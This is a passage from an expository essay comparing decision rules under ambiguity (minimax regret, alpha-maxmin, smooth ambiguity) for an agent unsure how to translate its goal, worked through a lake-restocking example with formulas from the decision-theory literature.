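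This sensitivity to size has a drawback. Suppose someone adds a far-fetched translation D, under which restocking is worth +1,000. The agent now does 1,000/1,005 of the project, over 99 per cent, because it can't give D a low weight. A maxmin agent has the same weakness only towards translations under which action is terrible. With minimax regret, an extreme translation can largely determine the decision whether it makes action very good or very bad, so the choice of which translations to include matters a great deal. Manski makes a similar point about policy makers, whose list of possible states is subjective but should not be arbitrary, and should be supported by plausible theory and data.

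### The share formula

The lake calculation works for any project with a neutral alternative. Let G be the project's largest gain under any translation and L its largest loss, both positive numbers. Doing a share x leaves a largest regret of G(1 − x) where the project helps and Lx where it harms. Setting the two equal gives

x = G / (G + L), with a largest regret of GL / (G + L).

With G = 10 and L = 5, the share is 2/3 and the largest regret is 10/3. The share is above zero whenever the project would help under at least one translation, and below one whenever it would do harm under at least one.

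If the agent must do all of the project or none of it, its largest regret is L if it acts and G if it doesn't, so it acts when G is greater than L. It would restock the whole lake, with a largest regret of 5. If it can divide the project, the largest regret falls to 10/3. Dividing a project can at most halve the largest regret, which happens when G and L are equal, as they are with the two rooms. Spending all its time in one room has a regret of 1 if the other room is the right one, while alternating has a regret of 1/2 under both translations. Maxmin and minimax regret agree here because the best available value is 1 whichever translation is right.

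Charles Manski reached the same formula from a different starting point. He studies planners whose data cannot settle which of two treatments is better, for example because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patients under the other treatment. Suppose the old treatment cures between 40 and 50 per cent of patients and the new one between 30 and 90 per cent. A maxmin planner gives everyone the old treatment, because its lower limit is higher, and she does this even if she is free to divide the patients. Under minimax regret, she compares the most she could lose by each choice. The old treatment might cure 50 percentage points fewer than the new one (90 − 40), and the new one might cure 20 fewer than the old (50 − 30). If everyone must have the same treatment, she chooses the new one. If she can divide the patients, she gives the new treatment to a fraction

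(U_new − L_old) / [(U_new − L_old) + (U_old − L_new)],

where U and L are the upper and lower limits. That is 50/70, or 5/7. When the value of the old treatment is known to be 0, and the new one's limits are G and −L, Manski's fraction becomes G/(G + L).

Rearranging his inequality shows that, in the all-or-nothing version, the planner chooses the treatment whose range has the higher midpoint, here 60 against 45. The planner has not assigned any weights to the best and worst cases, although the midpoint is the same as their average with equal weights.

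The 2023 paper on dosage gives figures for both versions. A trial has compared a full dose of a drug with no drug, but nobody has tested the dose in between. On a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving costs aside, the full dose gives patients an average welfare of 0.646, while the intermediate dose might give anything from 0.271 to 0.8125. A doctor with one patient gives the full dose, with a largest regret of 0.167. A public health planner gives the intermediate dose to about 31 per cent of patients and the full dose to the rest, which lowers the largest regret to 0.116. If the full dose costs 0.30 and the other options are free, the doctor switches to the untested intermediate dose, whereas under maxmin she would give no drug.

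### Dividing a project and drawing lots

Each all-or-nothing choice is best under some translations and worst under others, while a division falls in between under all of them. *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks* (Manski, 2005) uses this idea to show, in general, that minimax regret gives an innovation to some people and the old treatment to the rest. As more people receive the innovation, the largest regret rises from zero in the states where the old treatment is better and falls to zero in the states where the innovation is better. The two regret curves cross exactly once, at a share strictly between zero and one, and this is the minimax-regret share. The proof requires only that each treatment be better in some state and that the curves have no jumps.

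Welfare need not be linear for this to hold, but its shape affects the share that the agent restocks. Suppose the lake is worth 10 now under every translation, and full restocking would make it worth 20 under A, 14 under B and 5 under C. An agent that measures regret in these units restocks two thirds of the lake. If it instead measures regret in the logarithm of the lake's value, Manski's formula gives a half. At that share, the lake is worth three quarters of its best possible value under both A and C.

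With three or more options, the curves can cross more than once, and the agent may choose a single option. For example, if under each translation an indivisible scheme were worth exactly as much as two thirds of the restocking, the agent could carry out that scheme with the same largest regret.

When a project cannot be divided, the agent might draw lots instead. If it restocks the whole lake with probability 2/3 and otherwise does nothing, its expected regret is 10/3 under both A and C, the same as if it had done two thirds of the work. But 10/3 is an average over draws. After any one draw, the agent either restocks everything, with a regret of 5 if C is right, or does nothing, with a regret of 10 if A is right. It also has no reason to accept the result. Because it knows no more about the translations than before, applying the rule again would lead it to draw again, whatever the first result.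 Drawing lots therefore lowers the largest expected regret only if the agent can commit to the outcome.

Manski illustrates the difference with a made-up disease, x-pox. Everyone in a community has caught it and will die without treatment. One of two treatments works, doctors don't know which, and taking both is fatal. If the health agency gives each treatment to half the community, half will certainly survive. If it tosses one coin and gives everyone the same treatment, the expected number of survivors is the same, but either everyone lives or everyone dies. Tossing a coin for each person works as well as dividing the community, because in a large community about half will get each treatment. Similarly, an agent in charge of 300 similar lakes could draw separately for each and restock about 200, and its average regret would stay close to 10/3.

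One objection to dividing people between treatments is that it treats identical people differently. Manski replies that everyone has the same chance of each treatment, so they are treated equally before the draw, though he grants that they are not afterwards. Societies accept this for jury service, random tax audits and clinical trials. Manski also favours dividing because the planner learns from the results. This reason is weaker for translated goals, because watching the lake may not reveal which translation is right.

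Division is also sometimes impossible. A government can vary its carbon emissions rules from one firm to another, but the firms share one climate, so it can't confine the effects to those who emit. Similarly, if the agent releases half as many fish into a single lake and they breed until the lake is full, it has done the whole project.

Data can make division unnecessary. Manski describes a planner with results from a randomised trial of an innovation, where each patient either recovers or does not and welfare is linear. Under minimax regret, she gives everyone the innovation if enough trial patients recovered and gives it to nobody if too few did. She divides the population, if at all, only when the number is exactly at the threshold. This does not reverse the earlier result, because the planner's choice is still random before the trial, since it depends on which patients happen to take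 part. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* explains that sample data can randomise a choice as well as inform it. For the two rooms, data could only randomise the choice, and a coin would serve just as well.

### Options the agent will refuse

Regret can rise when the agent's situation improves, because it is measured from the best available option. Suppose again that the agent can plant native species along the shore, which is worth −2 under A, −1 under B and +6 under C. Minimax regret selects all of the planting and 4/5 of the restocking, close to the 7/9 that maxmin selects. The result is worth 6, 2.2 and 2 under the three translations, so the agent no longer does any damage under C. But its largest regret rises from 10/3 to 4, because the best it could do under C is now 6 instead of 0.

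Herman Chernoff raised the best-known objection to the rule in 1954, which is that an option the agent rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose the agent could drain the lake and turn it into a bed for native plants. This option, Z, is worth −30 under A and B and +20 under C, and the agent cannot do part of it or combine it with restocking.

| Option | Largest regret without Z | Regret under A with Z | Regret under B with Z | Regret under C with Z | Largest regret with Z |
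| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No restocking | 10 | 10 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Two thirds of the restocking | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 23.33 | 23.33 |
| All of the restocking | 5 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Draining the lake (Z) | not available | 40 | 34 | 0 | 40 |

The agent rejects Z, whose largest regret is 40. But Z raises the best value under C from 0 to 20, so restocking a share x now has a regret of 20 + 5x under C. That is its largest regret at every x, so the agent minimizes it by choosing x = 0. Adding an option that the agent rejects therefore moves it from doing two thirds of the project to doing none, although the values of restocking and inaction have not changed.

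Replacing Z with an intensive fish farm, worth +40 under A and −60 under B and C, pushes the agent the other way. The agent rejects the farm too, but it now does all of the restocking, because its largest regret is now falling short of 40 under A. Anyone who can add options to the agent's list can therefore steer it in either direction with proposals they know it will refuse. Neither addition would change the choice of a maxmin agent or of an expected-value agent with equal weights.

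The example assumes that the agent cannot randomise between Z and restocking. If it could, it would drain the lake with probability 5/13 and restock fully with probability 8/13, so it would no longer refuse Z. But it would still rank two thirds of the restocking above inaction when Z is unavailable and below inaction when Z is available.

An added option matters only if it is strictly better than all the others under at least one translation, because otherwise every benchmark stays the same. An offer to restock with sick fish, for instance, could not sway the agent. Inferior options can sway people, though. Gulko and Leung describe an experiment in which 36 per cent of participants chose a good pen over six dollars in cash. When a second group could also choose an ugly pen, 46 per cent took the good one. Marketers call this the decoy effect, and minimax regret rules it out.

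### The condition that gives way

Chernoff's objection relies on menu independence, the condition that the ranking of two options should not depend on what else is available. Maxmin satisfies this condition but violates the standard independence axiom, as the earlier example of mixing rooms showed. Stoye (2011) derived maxmin, minimax regret and several other statistical decision rules from related sets of axioms, and found that independence is the axiom that selects minimax regret over maxmin.

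Gulko and Leung set out the version of independence that Stoye uses. Write f ≽_M g when the agent ranks f at least as high as g on menu M. Then

f ≽_M g if and only if pf + (1 − p)h ≽_{pM + (1 − p)h} pg + (1 − p)h,

for every option h and every p strictly between 0 and 1. The menu on the right contains every option in M, each mixed with h in the same proportions. Minimax regret satisfies this because the value of h appears both in the benchmark and in the option, and cancels out. Each option's regret is simply p times what it was, so the ranking stays the same.

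In the rooms example, an agent that must spend all its time in either room a or room b has a largest regret of 1 either way, so it is indifferent. If each option is mixed half and half with b, the agent must choose between dividing its time evenly and spending it all in b. Under maxmin it prefers the even division, but under minimax regret it is still indifferent. The division falls short by 1/2 if b is right, and b alone falls short by 1/2 if a is right, because the agent can no longer spend all its time in a. If it could choose any division of its time, it would prefer an even one, as before.

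Gulko and Leung list a further condition, symmetry, which both rules satisfy. It requires that no translation, or group of translations, count as more likely than another. Expected value over translations violates it, even with equal weights. Suppose the agent finds that "native plants" could mean three slightly different things, all of which make restocking worth −5. With equal weights on the five translations, restocking now has an expected value of (10 + 4 − 15)/5, or −0.2, so the agent no longer chooses it. Splitting C into three makes no difference under maxmin or minimax regret.

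| Condition | Maxmin | Minimax regret | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Menu independence: other options do not affect the ranking of two options | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independence: mixing the whole menu with another option preserves the ranking | No | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry: no translation counts as more likely than another | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rule gives up one of the three. Whether menu independence is the right one to give up depends partly on how one understands the benchmark. A defender of minimax regret can say that a shortfall has to be measured against something, and that Z shows how much the agent could have achieved under C. That would be a good reason to take C more seriously if the agent might still choose Z. But the agent has already ruled Z out. Z adds the same 20 of regret whether or not the agent restocks, and restocking still does only 5 worth of damage under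 C.

A better reply is that menus matter only because the agent lacks a single set of weights. An agent with such weights could minimise its expected regret, which is the expected value of the benchmark minus the expected value of its choice. Since the benchmark is the same for every option, the agent would choose as if it were maximising expected value, and Z would have no effect. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) uses this connection to define ambiguity in terms of failures of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. On this view, the agent's response to Z is a symptom of the ambiguity, which explains the response but doesn't show that it is wise.

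Hayashi (2008), in *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence*, also lets choice depend on the available opportunities, but allows the agent to have some views about likelihood. One special case of his model, which includes Savage's rule, is minimax regret with a set of probability distributions. The agent computes each option's expected regret under every distribution and chooses the option whose largest expected regret is smallest. If the set contains every way of dividing the weight among A, B and C, the lake agent restocks two thirds as before. If the set caps C's weight at some value below 2/3, the agent does the whole project. A maxmin agent needs a cap below 4/9 to do the same.

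Menu dependence can also make an agent's choices inconsistent over time when its options change. Suppose Z is available today but not tomorrow. Today the agent plans to leave the lake alone, but tomorrow it restocks two thirds, even though it has learned nothing new about its goal. *Stopping with anticipated regret* (Hayashi, 2009) identifies two sources of such inconsistency, changing opportunities and the arrival of information. It compares a planner who works out the best plan as if she could commit to it with one who foresees what her later selves will do and plans around them. *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty* (Hayashi, 2008) examines how far choices can depend on context and still be consistent over time. The lake agent could keep to its plan by continuing to count Z among its options after it is gone, but it would then leave the lake alone indefinitely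 because of an option it had refused and could no longer take.

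## Alpha-maxmin, which weighs the worst translation against the best

Under alpha-maxmin, an option that the agent refuses cannot change how it ranks the others. The agent scores each option a by that option's own best and worst values,

V(a) = α · min_t U_t(a) + (1 − α) · max_t U_t(a),

and chooses the option with the highest score. As before, α (alpha) is the weight on the worst case, from 0 to 1, although some authors attach it to the best. An alpha of 1 gives maxmin, and an alpha of 0 makes the agent consider only the best case. A share x of the restocking is worth −5x at worst and 10x at best, so its score is x(10 − 15α). The agent does the whole project if alpha is below 2/3 and none of it if alpha is above 2/3.

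### From Hurwicz's note to the 2004 model

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed the rule in February 1951, in a three-page note for the Cowles Commission. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, a post on the blog M-Phi, he had in mind people whose evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities. His rule compares the best and worst states of the world, while the modern version compares the best and worst expected utilities over a set of probability distributions, which maxmin also uses in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory.

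In *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (2002, final version 2004), Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci set out to separate how much ambiguity a person perceives from how she reacts to it. They cite an experiment in which pedestrians in Berkeley would pay about $41 on average for a pair of bets on the temperature in San Francisco, but only $25 for similar bets on Istanbul. Other experiments have found people who like ambiguity. Ghirardato and colleagues therefore keep all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions except uncertainty aversion, which requires people to welcome a hedge.

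They call an act f unambiguously better than g if f still ranks at least as high when both are mixed with any third act, in any proportion. They prove that this happens exactly when f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every distribution in some set C, which they interpret as the ambiguity the person perceives. Her full ranking then gives each act a coefficient between 0 and 1, which is the weight she puts on the act's worst expected utility over C. The remaining weight goes on its best. Alpha-maxmin is the special case in which every act has the same coefficient. If C contains every distribution over the translations, the formula reduces to V.

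### A single dial for caution

The general threshold shows what alpha does. If a project gains at most G and loses at most L, a share x scores x[(1 − α)G − αL]. This is positive when

G/L > α/(1 − α), or equivalently α < G/(G + L).

With an alpha of 1/2, the agent acts if the largest gain exceeds the largest loss. With an alpha of 3/4, the gain must be more than three times the loss, and with 0.9, more than nine times. A designer can therefore choose any degree of caution without putting weights on the translations.

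The maxmin agent turned down the restocking even when it was worth −0.01 under C. An agent with an alpha of 0.9 would go ahead in that case, but would still refuse if the restocking were worth −500. Like maxmin, alpha-maxmin satisfies menu independence and symmetry.

The drawback is that the agent can forfeit as much as an expected-value agent, because both do either all of the restocking or none. A low alpha can also make the agent reckless. Draining the lake for native plants, worth −30 at worst and +20 at best, scores 20 − 50α. An agent with an alpha below 2/7 prefers this to restocking, and forfeits 40 if A is right.

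Far-fetched translations are as much of a problem for alpha-maxmin as for minimax regret. If someone adds a translation under which restocking is worth +1,000, the agent restocks unless alpha is above 0.995.

### Why the agent does all of the project or none

Doing more of the restocking multiplies its best and worst values by the same factor. The score therefore rises or falls steadily with x, and the agent chooses either the highest or the lowest x. Under minimax regret, the agent chooses an x in between, where the regrets under A and C are equal.

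G/(G + L) is still both the share of the project that minimax regret selects and the alpha below which an alpha-maxmin agent does the whole project. If 300 lakes each had an agent, and the agents' alphas were spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 200 lakes would be fully restocked.

Alpha-maxmin can again favor partial action when the agent's choice affects which translation is best or worst. In the two-room example, an agent that spends a share x of its time in room a, where x is at least 1/2, has a score of α(1 − x) + (1 − α)x. If alpha is below 1/2, more time in a raises the score, so the bolder agent stays there. If alpha is above 1/2, more time in a lowers the score, so the cautious agent alternates between the rooms and spends half its time in each.

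| Problem | Alpha at which the choice changes | Choice below it | Choice above it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restocking a stable lake | 2/3 | All of it | None of it |
| Restocking a deteriorating lake | 0.74 | All of it | 8/23 of it |
| Two rooms | 1/2 | One room | Half the time in each |
| Restocking, with shore planting also available | 1/4 | Restocking alone | Both projects |

In the deteriorating lake, a tiny change in alpha moves the agent from doing about a third of the project to doing all of it. When planting is available, an agent with an alpha above 2/3 still does all the planting but cuts the restocking to 7/9, which is the mix maxmin selects.

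### When it agrees with minimax regret

When alpha is 1/2, the agent acts in the same cases as a minimax-regret agent that must do all of a project or none of it. *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (D'Adamo, 2023) extends this to a planner who decides separately for each kind of person whether to provide a treatment. The planner knows only an upper and a lower limit on the benefit to each kind. Under either rule, the planner treats the people for whom the midpoint of these limits is positive.

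This holds only if she is free to treat exactly those people. Planners often have to follow a simpler rule, for reasons of budget, fairness or transparency. Suppose an agent must restock two lakes or neither. Restocking is worth between 2 and 3 in one lake and between −5 and 1 in the other, and the two values can vary independently. The midpoints add up to +0.5, so an alpha of 1/2 favours restocking both. D'Adamo measures regret against the best decision for each lake separately, even though the agent cannot make separate decisions. By that measure, restocking both could forfeit up to 5 and restocking neither up to 4, so an agent that minimises its maximum regret restocks neither. If regret is measured against the best available option, as before, the maximum is 3 for restocking both and 4 for restocking neither, so both rules favour restocking both.

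D'Adamo also applied these ideas to data from a study of subsidised job training in the United States. Both maxmin rules he considered would have assigned nobody to training.

### Translations in the middle

Translation B has no effect on the lake agent's decision. Restocking could be worth 9.9 under B, or −4.9, and its score would be the same. Hurwicz showed later in 1951 that this follows from four conditions that look harmless, and Arrow and Hurwicz (2011), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, an appendix to a 1977 book that went online in 2011, give a later version of the result. The M-Phi post states the conditions as follows:

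- The ranking is transitive, and every option ranks as high as itself.
- An option that is at least as good in every state ranks at least as high, and one that is better in every state ranks higher.
- Exchanging values between states does not change an option's rank.
- If two options each have the same value in two states, merging those states does not change how the options compare.

The lake example shows how the proof works. One option has values (10, −5, −5) under translations A, B and C, and another has (−5, 10, 10). Each has the same value under B as under C, so the agent can merge those two translations. That leaves (10, −5) and (−5, 10), which have the same values in a different order, so the agent is indifferent between them. Reordering (−5, 10, 10) gives (10, 10, −5), so (10, −5, −5) ranks equal to (10, 10, −5). Restocking, at (10, 4, −5), is at least as good as (10, −5, −5) and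 no better than (10, 10, −5) under every translation, so it must rank equal to both.

Other rules could also meet the conditions by weighing the best and worst cases differently. But any rule that meets them is indifferent between restocking and a version with hardier fish worth (10, 10, −5), although the hardier fish are never worse and are better by 6 under B. The agent could break such ties in favour of the better option, but that would not help with a third version worth (10.1, −4.9, −5). Any agent with an alpha below 1 prefers this version to the hardier fish, although it is only 0.1 better under A and is 14.9 worse under B.

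B also made no difference to minimax regret's choice in the original project, but the rule would select the hardier fish. If the agent must choose one of these two versions at full scale or do nothing, ordinary restocking has a regret of 6 under B, while the hardier fish have a largest regret of 5. Hurwicz's theorem doesn't apply to minimax regret because the rule's ranking of two options depends on which other options are available. A commenter on the M-Phi post drew a different conclusion, that someone who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way to weigh the cases in the middle.

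### Hedges that the agent turns down

An agent with an alpha below 1/2 prefers one room to an even division of its time, so it declines a hedge that maxmin and minimax regret both choose. With more translations, even a very cautious agent may decline the hedge. Suppose there is a third room, c, which looks the same as the others but is locked, and a third translation says that c is the right one. Staying in a is worth 1 at best and 0 at worst, so it scores 1 − α. Alternating between a and b is worth 1/2 at best and 0 at worst, so it scores half that. The agent therefore stays in one room at any alpha below 1. Under minimax regret it would alternate, which lowers its largest regret from 1 to 1/2.

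If all the rooms are open, the agent can secure some value under every translation. With n rooms, dividing its time evenly is worth 1/n whichever translation is right, so the agent hedges only if alpha is above 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9 for ten rooms. How cautiously the agent acts at a given alpha therefore depends on how many translations it has found.

### Telling alpha from the translation set

Someone who watches the agent's choices may not be able to work out its alpha. If the agent restocks the lake, its alpha may be below 2/3, or it may be a maxmin agent that has ruled out C. Watching more choices does not always reveal which kind of agent it is. In the two rooms, an agent with an alpha of 3/4 values every option at 3/4 of its worst value plus 1/4 of its best. A maxmin agent that lets each translation's weight range from 1/4 to 3/4 values every option the same way, so the two agents will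 never choose differently.

The 2004 model was meant to separate the two by finding the set C first. But for the agent with an alpha of 3/4, the mixing test finds the narrower set, with weights between 1/4 and 3/4. Relative to that set, the agent always goes by the worst case, so its coefficient is 1. An agent with an alpha of 1/4 produces the same set and a coefficient of 0. Eichberger, Grant and colleagues (2011) proved a general result in *The α-MEU model*. With finitely many states, an alpha-maxmin ranking satisfies the 2004 axioms if and only if alpha is 0 or 1. Intermediate values can satisfy them when there are infinitely many states, but an agent with three translations has only three states.

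Later theorists repaired the model in different ways. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2015) identify events to which the person does assign probabilities, and define the set as every distribution that agrees with her on those events. Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yves Le Yaouanq (2022) use two rankings. The first covers only the comparisons that the person considers beyond dispute, and reveals the set. The second covers the choices she makes when she has to choose, and reveals alpha once the set is known. The two-ranking approach suits translated goals well, because an agent can report which options are better under every translation it still takes seriously.

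Hartmann (2021, final version 2023) gives axioms for the model that allow finitely many states. They use complementary pairs, which are options whose values always add up to the same total, as those of rooms a and b do. The difference between the two options' scores does not depend on alpha, so it gives information only about the set.

A designer who writes both alpha and the translation set into an agent already knows them, but she faces the problem again if she wants to copy alpha from people.

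### Who sets alpha

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, reanalysed a 2014 experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices about how to divide a budget among three accounts. Only one account would pay out. Participants knew that one account had a 1/3 chance of paying out, but not how the remaining 2/3 was split between the other two. For each value of alpha, Dembo and colleagues calculated how far they would have to shrink a person's budgets before her choices fitted alpha-maxmin.

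On average, the rule fitted worst when alpha was near 0 or 1, and best when it was slightly above 1/2. The best value was below 0.65 for nearly everyone. When several values fitted a person equally well, Dembo and colleagues recorded the one closest to 1/2, so some people's actual values may be more extreme than the recorded ones. A model that gives every account the same probability fitted 69 participants better than alpha-maxmin did, while alpha-maxmin fitted 66 better.

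An agent with an alpha of 0.6 would restock the whole lake. But Dembo and colleagues get these values by assuming that people considered every possible split of the unknown 2/3. The choices of a person with an alpha of 0.6 fit maxmin equally well if she thinks that each unknown probability lies between about 0.27 and 0.40. The designer therefore can't tell from the experiment whether to copy the 0.6 or maxmin. If she copies maxmin and lets the agent consider every weighting of the translations, it does nothing instead of restocking the lake.

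A single weight on the worst case may not describe even one person. *Preferences with changing ambiguity aversion* (Xue, 2017) lets the weight vary by option, partly because an experiment found that people mind ambiguity less when their guaranteed payoff is higher. This makes the weight even harder to infer, because any larger set of distributions can produce the same ranking with different weights.

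The choice also has a moral side. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner who can either fully protect two of three buildings against an earthquake or give all three a two-thirds chance of surviving. If she protects two, exactly one building will collapse. If she protects all three equally, the expected number of collapses is still one, but nobody knows how the collapses are related. Exactly one building might always fall, or there might be a one-in-three chance of losing all three together. The paper shows that, under alpha-maxmin, a preference for the equal division goes with a liking for ambiguity or risk. A designer who sets a high alpha to prevent disasters may therefore also be telling the agent to leave one building unprotected in such a case.

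## Smooth ambiguity, which averages over translations with added caution

An agent that follows the smooth ambiguity rule takes every translation into account, including those in the middle that alpha-maxmin ignores. It puts a weight μ_t on each translation t, with the weights adding up to 1, and gives each option the score

V = Σ_t μ_t · φ(U_t),

where U_t is the option's value under t and φ (phi) is an increasing function. If φ is concave, meaning that its graph flattens as values rise, the agent tends to prefer, of two options with the same average value, the one whose value varies less between translations.

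### Beliefs in the weights, caution in the curve

The rule comes from *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2002; published in final form in 2005). Their decision maker is unsure which of several probability models is right, and they wanted to vary her caution while holding her beliefs fixed. This is hard under maxmin, because a larger set of distributions can mean either that she knows less or that she is more cautious.

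Their solution is to consider bets on which model is right as well as ordinary options. They assume that her choices between lotteries with known chances maximise expected utility and reveal a utility function u. She also maximises expected utility when she bets on which model is right, but with weights μ and a utility function v that may differ from u. She values an ordinary option as if it were a bet that pays, under each model, the sure amount she finds as good as the option under that model. The formula for V follows, with φ equal to v applied to the inverse of u. This φ is concave exactly when she is more cautious about which model is right than about lotteries with known chances. For instance, she may guess that one expert has a 20 per cent chance of being the best informed, but trust that guess less than a known chance of 20 per cent.

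For translated goals, μ records how plausible the agent finds each translation and φ how much it dislikes depending on one. A designer can change either without touching the other. Klibanoff and colleagues measure caution by the ratio −φ″/φ′, and show that a constant positive ratio requires the exponential form

φ(v) = −e^(−av), with a above 0.

Here a equals the ratio, so a larger a means more caution. With this form, adding the same amount to every value doesn't change the ranking of options.

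### How much of the lake the agent restocks

With equal weights on A, B and C, a share x of the restocking scores

−(1/3)[e^(−10ax) + e^(−4ax) + e^(5ax)].

The score is highest where 10e^(−10ax) + 4e^(−4ax) = 5e^(5ax), which gives ax ≈ 0.079. The agent therefore restocks about 0.079/a of the lake, or all of it if a is below 0.079.

| Caution a | Share restocked | Regret under A | Regret under B | Regret under C |
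| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 9.2 | 3.7 | 0.4 |

When a is about 0.12, the agent restocks two thirds, the same share as under minimax regret. No other a above 0.079 gives that share, so the two rules match here only by coincidence.

A simpler project shows what determines the share. Suppose a project gains G with weight μ and loses L with weight 1 − μ. At the best share, a little more of the project adds as much to the score through the gain as it subtracts through the loss, so μG·e^(−aGx) = (1 − μ)L·e^(aLx). Taking logarithms gives

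x = ln[μG / ((1 − μ)L)] / [a(G + L)],

which the agent rounds to 0 if it is negative and to 1 if it is above 1. The logarithm is positive exactly when μG is greater than (1 − μ)L, which is also when the project has a positive expected value. The agent therefore acts in the same cases as an expected-value agent, but often on a smaller scale.

This makes small errors in the weights do less harm. When A and B have equal weight, the expected-value agent switches from doing the whole project to doing none of it as C's weight passes 7/12. A smooth-ambiguity agent with an a of 0.1 already does only about 10 per cent of the project when C has a weight of 55 per cent, so a further rise in C's weight changes little. Splitting C into three translations with equal weights still stops both agents altogether. Smooth ambiguity also doesn't settle whether the agent can justify any weights at all.

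Extreme translations have less influence than they do under the other rules. If someone adds a translation under which restocking is worth +1,000, and all four have equal weight, the agent still restocks a share of 0.079/a. The exponential φ never rises above zero, and at that share it is already so close to zero under the new translation that restocking more would add almost nothing. Extreme losses still matter, but in proportion to their weight. In the earlier case where restocking was worth −500 under C, with 1 per cent of the weight, a smooth-ambiguity agent with a = 0.1 does about 0.6 per cent of the project and loses 3.2 if C is right.

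All of this assumes the agent can restock part of the lake. If it must restock all or none of it, it goes ahead only if a is below about 0.17, although the expected value is +3 at any a.

### Why a smooth curve leaves no range of inaction

Suppose the agent can either restock at a price p per unit of the project or remove fish and receive p, and that removing fish reverses the signs of all three values. As before, the maxmin agent does nothing at any price between −5 and 10.

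The maxmin agent's worst-case value has a kink at inaction. With a price of zero, it falls by 5 per unit of restocking and by 10 per unit of removal. The smooth-ambiguity agent's score has no kink. A small first step towards restocking changes the score by φ′(0) times 3 − p, where 3 − p is the step's average value net of the price. Caution has a negligible effect on such a small step because it depends on the step's square. The agent therefore restocks a little at any price below 3, removes a little at any price above 3, and does nothing only when the price is exactly 3.

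Klibanoff and colleagues illustrate the gradual response with an investor who divides a dollar between a safe asset that pays 1.15 and an ambiguous one that pays either 1 or 2. The chance of the higher payment is either 1/4 or 3/4, and she gives the two possibilities equal weight. With no aversion to ambiguity, she puts 13 per cent of her money in the safe asset. She puts in 34 per cent when a is 20 and 68 per cent when a is 200, but she never stops investing in the ambiguous asset entirely.

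Some economists see the lack of a kink as a weakness. Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, points out that kinks help to explain behaviour in asset markets, and cites experimental evidence that they matter in portfolio choice. For an artificial agent, the lack of a kink is a weakness if the designer wants the agent to leave things alone until the case for acting is strong. With a smooth φ, the agent will take at least a small action whenever the average is positive, however large a is.

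In the two-room example, a smooth-ambiguity agent with equal weights spends half its time in each room. Unlike an alpha-maxmin agent with an alpha below 1, it still does so when there is a locked third room, because the translation that favours the locked room adds the same amount to every score. With a weight of 0.6 on the first room and an a of 1, it spends about 70 per cent of its time there.

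### Between expected value and maxmin

With a straight φ, the rule is simply expected value. The other limit is easiest to see by converting the score into a certainty equivalent, the value which, if the agent received it under every translation, would be exactly as good as the option. For the exponential φ this is

CE = −(1/a) ln Σ_t μ_t e^(−aU_t).

As a grows, the term for the worst translation outweighs the others. The certainty equivalent never falls below the worst value and is at most ln(1/μ_w)/a above it, where μ_w is the weight on the worst translation. This gap shrinks to zero as a increases, so the rule approaches maxmin over the translations with positive weight. Klibanoff and colleagues prove this for any sequence of φ whose curvature grows without bound. In the limit, the sizes of the positive weights have no effect, but translations with zero weight are still excluded. In practice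 a may not need to be enormous, since smooth preferences with strong enough aversion are essentially identical to maxmin ones, according to *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019).

The rule also resembles maxmin before the limit. Borgonovo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity*, rewrite it as a worst case over all possible weights, in which implausible weights count for less. For the exponential φ, this becomes

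CE = min_q [Σ_t q_t U_t + (1/a) · KL(q, μ)],

where q is any set of weights and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from μ, the measure that de Blanc uses to compare models. An imaginary adversary picks the weights but pays for moving them away from μ, and pays less as a rises. For the lake, whenever the agent does only part of the project, the adversary's weights are about 17 per cent on A, 27 on B and 56 on C. With these weights, further restocking is worth nothing on average, so the agent stops.

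Borgonovo and colleagues use this form for an investor who learns about a share's expected return from its price. Her aversion to ambiguity makes her give more weight to bad returns, so she invests less. They prefer this form to a concave φ partly because a concave φ can make an agent abandon its own plans as it learns.

### Mean minus variance

When a times the spread of values is small, the exponentials in the certainty equivalent are close to 1 − aU + a²U²/2. Using ln(1 + z) ≈ z − z²/2 and dropping higher powers of a gives

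CE ≈ mean − (a/2) · variance.

For the lake, the mean is 3x and the variance is 38x², so the approximation is 3x − 19ax². This is highest at x = 3/(38a), or 0.079/a, which agrees with the exact answer to two significant figures. This agreement is partly luck, because the three values are spread fairly evenly around their mean. When restocking is worth −500 with a weight of 1 per cent, the approximation gives about 18 per cent more restocking than the exact rule.

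With a large a, the approximation can give absurd results. Take an option worth 10 under one translation and 0 under another, with equal weights and an a of 1. Its mean is 5 and its variance is 25, so the approximation values it at −7.5, below inaction, even though it is never worse than inaction under either translation. The true certainty equivalent is about +0.7. A designer who simplifies the rule to mean minus variance should therefore check that a is small compared with the stakes.

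### Epstein's urns

Epstein argues that, contrary to its inventors' claim, the model does not separate beliefs from caution. His first thought experiment uses two urns. The first holds one red ball and two others that are blue or green. The second holds one ball labelled r and two labelled b or g, in unknown proportions. A ball drawn from the second urn determines the colours of the two unknown balls in the first. If r comes up, one is blue and one is green. If b comes up, both are blue, and if g comes up, both are green.

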